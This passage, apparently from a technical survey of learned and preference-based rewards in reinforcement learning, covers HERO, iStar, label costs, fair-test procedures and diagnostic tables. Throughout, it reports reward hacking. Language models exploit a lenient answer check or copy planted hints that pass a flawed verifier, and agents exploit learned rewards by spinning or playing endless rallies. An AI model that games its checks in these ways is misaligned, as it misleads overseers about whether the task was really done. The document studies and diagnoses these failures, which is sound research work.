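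Besides shaping rewards, preference scores can help when the check wrongly rejects answers. If the check rejects a whole group that includes a right answer, the reward model may still rank that answer first. To test this, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems for which the check had rejected the model's answers. On the easy-to-check tests, training with the check alone ended at 47.4%, slightly below the starting model's 48.2%. HERO reached 56.8%, but preference scores alone reached 55.1%, so the reward model accounts for most of the gain.

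Without the check, however, training with the reward model could make accuracy collapse on the same kind of problem. In one run, the model's average reward score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. With the same reward model, accuracy stayed near 80% on problems that the program could check. The 55.1% must come from a point in training before any such collapse, and a designer would need reliable marks on some other problems to know when to stop.

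A check can also be too lenient. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, asked models to put the final answer in a box, but their default check accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. Over time, the models stopped using boxes. A stricter check prevented this without reducing accuracy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment designed to create a more serious case. The check tests only the last pair of symbols in a longer answer. Each question includes a hint in which that pair is right and the rest is wrong, so copying the hint earns the same reward as solving the problem.

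HERO's bands can't correct an error like that, because an answer that passes the check gets at least 0.95, however low the reward model scores it. To correct the check, a preference score has to be able to override it, but then mistakes in the preferences can override it too. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), developers have used both preference models and language-model judges to catch answers that satisfy a check without doing what the user asked. Both methods need an additional model in memory throughout training.

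Faulty checks also affect evaluation. In the HERO experiments, GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the reference answer for the two hard-to-check test sets. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic marking, notes that the same training method has received different scores in papers that used different graders.

### Step rewards from successful and failed runs

A language model that shops on a website takes many steps before it succeeds or fails, so a mark at the end leaves it with a credit assignment problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, address this with iStar. Like SORS in control tasks, it compares complete runs by their outcome and infers a reward for each step:

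1. The agent attempts each task eight times.
2. The program pairs successful attempts with failed ones.
3. A second language model, usually a copy of the agent at the start, trains on these pairs.
4. The program rewards each of the agent's steps according to how much more likely the second model is to take it than the agent's previous version was.

The reward for a step is

r = β log [P(step under the second model) / P(step under the previous agent)],

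with β = 0.05. If the second model makes a step four times as likely, the reward is 0.05 × log 4, or about 0.07. If it makes the step half as likely, the reward is about −0.03.

The second model learns by minimizing

loss = −log logistic(sum of r over the successful run − sum of r over the failed run).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, except that the log-ratio replaces a separate reward network. The idea comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preferred and rejected answers.

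The agent's training adds two advantages with equal weight. One compares each attempt's outcome with those of the other seven, and the other compares each step's reward with those of all the steps in the group. If all eight attempts fail, the outcome advantages are zero and there are no pairs to learn from, but the second model can still rate the steps using what it learned from other tasks. These ratings are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. If half the attempts in a group succeed, each step of a successful attempt gets an outcome advantage of 1, so a rating two standard deviations below average would still discourage that step.

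Liu and colleagues tested iStar with agents based on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop with over a million products and buys one that fits an instruction. In VisualSokoban, it is given a picture of a small room and must push boxes onto targets, where a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Averaged over three runs, agents trained with iStar succeeded 86.5% of the time in WebShop and 91.7% in VisualSokoban, compared with 77.4% and 86.3% for RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that uses only the outcome. In WebShop, iStar reached RLOO's final score in about half as many training steps.

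They also tried other ways of using the learned rewards, with one run each:

| Training | WebShop success | VisualSokoban success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Step rewards added to the outcome before calculating advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| A learned reward for every token (a word or part of a word) | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Direct addition helped here, unlike in HERO's experiments, but it produced well under half of the gain. One likely reason is that combining all of a run's step rewards into one number loses the information about which steps were good.

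*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the pairs with a label of right or wrong for each answer. PRIME, a method of this kind that rewards every token, reached 81.5% in WebShop. Token rewards learned from pairs reached nearly the same score, 82.0%, so iStar's advantage over PRIME probably comes mostly from scoring whole steps rather than from using pairs.

In the third test, SOTOPIA, two language models act out a social situation, such as a negotiation. There is no automatic check, so GPT-4o rates how well the agent achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper reports gains of 14% and 48% on the hardest scenarios, but these figures are the differences in points multiplied by 100. The scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 (about 2%) when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 (about 7%) when it talked to GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o rated the results in both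 training and testing, the gains may partly reflect GPT-4o's tendencies as a rater.

### The price of a denser reward

Liu and colleagues compare methods after the same number of training steps, but iStar also trains a second language model, usually as large as the agent. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, lists as advantages that iStar needs no explicit reward model and no repeated attempts from the middle of a run. This saves a good deal of computation compared with some alternatives, but training the second model still takes memory and time that the agent could have used for more attempts.

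Singh and colleagues studied a step reward that involves no preferences. The program stops an answer at five points, has the model write several continuations from each, and uses the share that end correctly to estimate the chance of success. With the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 1.5 points higher than one trained with GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of the generated text. With the same amount of generated text, GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. It finished 7.8 points ahead when computing time was equal.

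Preference scores take much less compute than this, because the reward model reads each finished answer only once. In the RLRR experiments, 100 training steps took 72.8 hours of GPU time with the automatic check alone and 79.1 hours with the ranking model added, an increase of about 9%. The losses that Singh and colleagues measured therefore don't apply to HERO or RLRR, though it would be fairer to give the check-only run 9% more time than to compare the two methods at an equal number of steps.

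They also found a way to avoid groups with identical marks that took less compute. Before each update, a small predictor estimated the model's chance of solving each of 24 questions, and training mostly used questions with a chance near one half. With the same amount of generated text, this raised one small model's accuracy by 1.7 points and another's by 0.8. Plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of those gains.

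## Testing whether the learned reward helped and tracing failures

An improvement that seems to come from a learned reward can instead come from more computing time, a lucky random seed or better tuning, such as the higher learning rate that helped plain GRPO. A designer who has a true reward can rule out most of these explanations with a fair test.

### A fair test

1. Judge every agent by its true return, leaving out bonuses and learned rewards.
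2. Train other agents on the true reward alone, on the true reward plus a novelty bonus, and on a dense reward written by hand.
3. Give every method the same tuning effort and computing time.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with enough random seeds.
5. Train another set of agents on a reward fitted to shuffled labels.
6. Add the cost of the labels to the cost of training.

Even the true return can mislead if the environment has a loophole, as in NetHack's oracle task, so the designer should also watch some runs.

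The agents trained with a novelty bonus show whether any encouragement to explore would have been enough. If a hand-written penalty for the distance between the gripper and the handle gets the drawer open as quickly as the learned reward does, the designer didn't need to collect preference labels.

Tuning includes the choice of algorithm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) repeated the 2017 method with DQN in place of A3C. With similar numbers of synthetic labels, DQN scored 1,600 on Enduro to A3C's 0, but only 3,000 on BeamRider to A3C's 10,000. They also found that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward, so a designer who rescales the learned reward but not the true reward gives the learned reward an unfair advantage.

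Five seeds per method can be too few to tell whether a learned reward helped. Suppose the learned reward raises the true return by 100 points, and runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 100. With five seeds per method, the standard error of the difference is 100 × √(2/5), or about 63, so the gain is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 16 seeds per method, the standard error is about 35 and the gain is 2.8 standard errors. Each seed should also repeat the labelling and fitting, because two sets of labels can produce different rewards. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) did this for their own method, collecting new answers from the language model for each seed.

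Shuffling the labels keeps the same pairs and the same answers but assigns the answers to the pairs at random. Everything else stays the same, including the network and its output range. If agents trained with shuffled labels still beat agents trained on the true reward alone, the preferences can't be the reason. Müller and Kudenko's door-opening agents improved even when every label was wrong, which shows why this control is needed. A single shuffle can favour good or bad behaviour by chance, so it is best to use several.

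Language models can improve a great deal even with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025. Qwen may have seen the older problems before. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

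*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation. Many algorithms clip their updates to keep them small, and with clipping, random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. The effect also depends on the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints from different stages of one OLMo-2 model's original training and trained both on the same answers and random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The shuffled-label control therefore has to use the same starting model as the main experiment.

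### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The training run took a day and cost about $25 in computing. Suppose the labels let the agent reach the same true return with a fraction s less computing. They pay for themselves if

s × cost of computing > cost of labels.

On the $25 run, the saving s would have to exceed 36/25, or 144%, so the labels would cost more than they saved even if they made training instant. On a $250 run, the break-even saving is 36/250, or 14.4%. Ten $25 runs could also share one set of labels, but the learned reward would then stay fixed while the agents changed, which makes reward hacking more likely.

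These are historical prices for both labour and computing. The cost of an AI labeller depends on the tokens used per comparison and the model's current price. If a comparison takes 1,000 tokens and the model costs P dollars per million tokens, 5,000 comparisons cost 5P dollars. At an assumed price of $1 per million, the labels cost $5, so they break even if they save 20% of a $25 run or 2% of a $250 run. At $5 per million, they cost as much as the whole $25 run. Long reasoning or video clips can multiply the number of tokens, and the 500,000 comparisons used for Motif would cost $500 even at the lower price. A small open model may have no price per token, but the total should still include its computing time.

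This calculation assumes that the agent would eventually have learned the task without labels. If it wouldn't have, the designer has to decide what a working agent is worth.

### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward rises while the true return falls | The agent has found behaviour that the learned reward overrates | Score a good agent's runs with the learned reward. If they score lower than the failing agent's runs, the reward is at fault |
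| Episodes stretch or end early | The learned reward is too high or too low at every step, which makes extra time profitable or costly | Add padded clips to the comparisons, or give all episodes the same length |
| The agent repeats a loop | A bonus rewards the same progress again and again | Add up the true and learned rewards separately over one lap |
| Results change with the wording of the prompt | The prompts favour different behaviour, or one of them leads the agent to a loophole | Label the same pairs with several prompts, and watch the resulting agents |
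| The gain vanishes when the true reward is dense | The learned reward was only making up for a sparse or delayed reward | Try a hand-written dense reward or reward redistribution, which need no labels |

Some failures have causes other than the learned reward. The ARMS agents stepped back and forth because the true reward function rewarded them for it. In the Seaquest game, Ibarz and colleagues' agents never learned to bring their submarine to the surface. The researchers had replaced the ends of episodes with a small penalty, which the agents could more than offset by staying underwater and shooting more enemies. The agents scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the game score.

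Changing the prompt doesn't always change the result. For an insulin-dosing task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had Gemini 3 label comparisons using either a realistic description of the goal or a far more detailed one. The two fitted rewards produced rankings that correlated with the true ranking at 0.85 and 0.84. But similar average results can hide different behaviour. The two NetHack prompts led to similar game scores, although only one produced the oracle trick.

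### Labels that miss later behaviour

Christiano and colleagues looked for the sources of failure by changing one part of their method at a time. They used 700 synthetic labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

When all the labels were collected at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner loses most points, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and very few won ones. In the full method, labelling continues throughout training, and its rate falls by about half each time the training time doubles.

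Single frames also worked worse than clips on the robotics tasks, and matching the clips' results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People took a while to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which time was roughly proportional to length.

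In another test, relevant to designers who already have a true reward, the program gave the reward network the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparisons. On the robotics tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

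Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games with human demonstrations and up to 6,800 labels. The agents beat those trained on the game score in two games, Pong and Private Eye. To see what happens when labelling stops, the researchers then froze the learned reward from the best run on each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

The new agents trained on the finished reward did not do significantly better on any game, although a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, the researchers saw temporary drops in score but no lasting reward hacking, because new labels could correct the reward once the agent began exploiting it often.

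### Mistaken labels and misguided hints

Most of these experiments used synthetic labels. When Ibarz and colleagues used human labellers, the agents did better on BeamRider, clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about the same on most of the other games.

The human labellers made mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs. Adding errors to synthetic labels at similar rates had little effect on most games but a large effect on Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so most pairs are ties and few labels contain any information about the goal.

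Some of the harm came from labellers who were trying to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized dying, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour.

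In 2017, similar hints had helped the Enduro agent, so human shaping can work in either direction.

A designer can separate the possible causes of a failure by comparing the learned reward with the true one over many segments of play. If the two agree when the labels are synthetic but not when they are human, the human labels are the problem. Adding a known share of errors to the synthetic labels then shows how much of the mismatch could come from random mistakes, and how much from labellers who want something different from the true reward.

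### Accurate predictions, bad policies

A learned reward can fail even when the labels are perfect. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) recorded runs in which simulated robots mixed expert actions with random ones. A program compared the runs by their true return. They fitted a reward to 52,326 of these comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons between other runs. They then trained agents on the learned reward alone, with three seeds per task.

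| Task | Correct predictions on test comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the failing agent than to the agent trained on the true reward, so poor training wasn't the cause of the failures. For the reaching arm, the failing agent had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward and −42.7 under the true reward, while the agent trained on the true reward had returns of 3.4 and −5.6.

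The arm had learned to spin as fast as possible. Speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the recorded runs, so the learned reward contained a small bonus for speed. The arm didn't spin nearly that fast in any recorded run, so the test comparisons didn't expose the error.

The trained feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head because the spoon approached from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. As a simplified example, suppose the spoon is x centimetres in front of the mouth and the true reward is −|x|. A learned reward of −x is identical while the spoon is in front of the mouth, so it correctly predicts every comparison between runs where it stays there. If the robot moves the spoon to 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 but the learned reward is +10.

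Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped the reaching arm a lot but not the feeding robot, whose main error involved a relevant input. Missing inputs also caused failures. When the reward network's inputs left out the food's position, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward with the same information missing succeeded 99% of the time. The reward network therefore needs inputs that capture whatever the labeller is judging, even if the agent can do the task without them.

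Tien and colleagues tried two remedies. They used a second network to detect when the agent strayed from the recorded behaviour and penalized it for doing so, but the agent exploited that network too and did even worse. They also ran 50 rounds in which they added comparisons with the agent's newest runs, and performance stayed poor. The second result seems to conflict with the Atari experiments, where new labels stopped reward hacking. But Tien and colleagues call their test preliminary, and it started from a reward and an agent that had already gone wrong, which may be harder to correct.

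The problem was milder on HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned and true rewards roughly matched on which agent was better. The agents in these experiments had no access to the true reward. If the feeding robot had trained on the true reward and used the learned one only as a potential, the error might have done no more than lengthen training.

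*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar fault. The researchers fitted a reward to comparisons in which a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. The learned reward ranked 98% of similar test pairs correctly, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With image inputs, the swap reduced accuracy from 83% to 17%, so the reward was mostly following colour.

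Their remedy adds a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and trains the network to predict the preference from features related to that reason. When the network also trained on a second task in which the larger cube was blue, adding reasons raised its accuracy with swapped colours from 60% to 82%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the labels had reasons. A program wrote all the reasons, and human explanations may be less consistent.

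For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists an answer's length and style as features that a reward model can mistake for quality. *Position* (2026) compared how three reward models and humans ranked robot runs. On tool use, the models ranked 52% to 62% of pairs correctly, little better than chance. The paper argues that such models need training data with more examples of failure.

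### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Developers usually check a learned reward on comparisons held out from training. These typically come from the same kinds of runs as the training comparisons, but the agent then searches for whatever behaviour has the highest learned reward. Suppose one behaviour in 1,000 has a reward that is far too high, and all other rewards are exactly right. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include that behaviour, so accuracy is at least 99.8%, yet an agent that finds it will prefer it to everything else. The 1,770 test comparisons in the study by Tien and colleagues came from just 60 runs, which would have only about a 6% chance of including such a behaviour.

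Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores rescaling and potential-based shaping. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded runs (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that agents reached during training (0.707 against 0.598).

A designer with a true reward can also rank complete runs by both rewards and measure how well the rankings agree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this in 2026 with 500 runs per task, using a coefficient between −1 and 1. Without ties, a value of 0.9 means that the two rewards put 95% of pairs of runs in the same order. But the runs came from agents trained on the true reward, so a high coefficient doesn't rule out errors in how the learned reward scores behaviour that only it would encourage.

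Accuracy also doesn't measure how quickly an agent will learn. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that a reward can rank every answer correctly but give almost the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to write, which leaves the model very little to learn from. They prove that the time needed to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward across those answers. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound becomes ten times larger.

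One experiment used an existing reward model as the true reward and fitted several others to its preferences, all on the same scale. It also included a flattened version of the true reward, which ranked answers in the same order but reduced the differences between their scores. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with the flattened version than with fitted rewards that ranked only 59% to 66% of that model's own answers correctly.

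For the first couple of passes through the training data, one of the fitted rewards worked better than the true reward. It separated the model's answers more clearly, as reward shaping is meant to do. With longer training on fitted rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. The rewards most likely to cause hacking were accurate on answers from a standard dataset but much less accurate on the language model's own answers.

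Results from control tasks are mixed. In *ResponseRank*, more accurate rewards generally led to better policies. The method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) predicted preferences at least as well as four other methods, but the paper reports only that the resulting policies were competitive.

A poor fit can also be harmless. Of the nine games that Ibarz and colleagues studied, Enduro had the worst-fitting reward, with a loss more than four times the lowest possible value. Points in Enduro build up continuously with speed, so many clips differ by a single point, and the network couldn't tell them apart. But it did learn to penalize crashes, and the agent played well. The most direct check is therefore to train an agent briefly on the learned reward, measure its true return, and test the reward's accuracy again on that agent's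 own runs.
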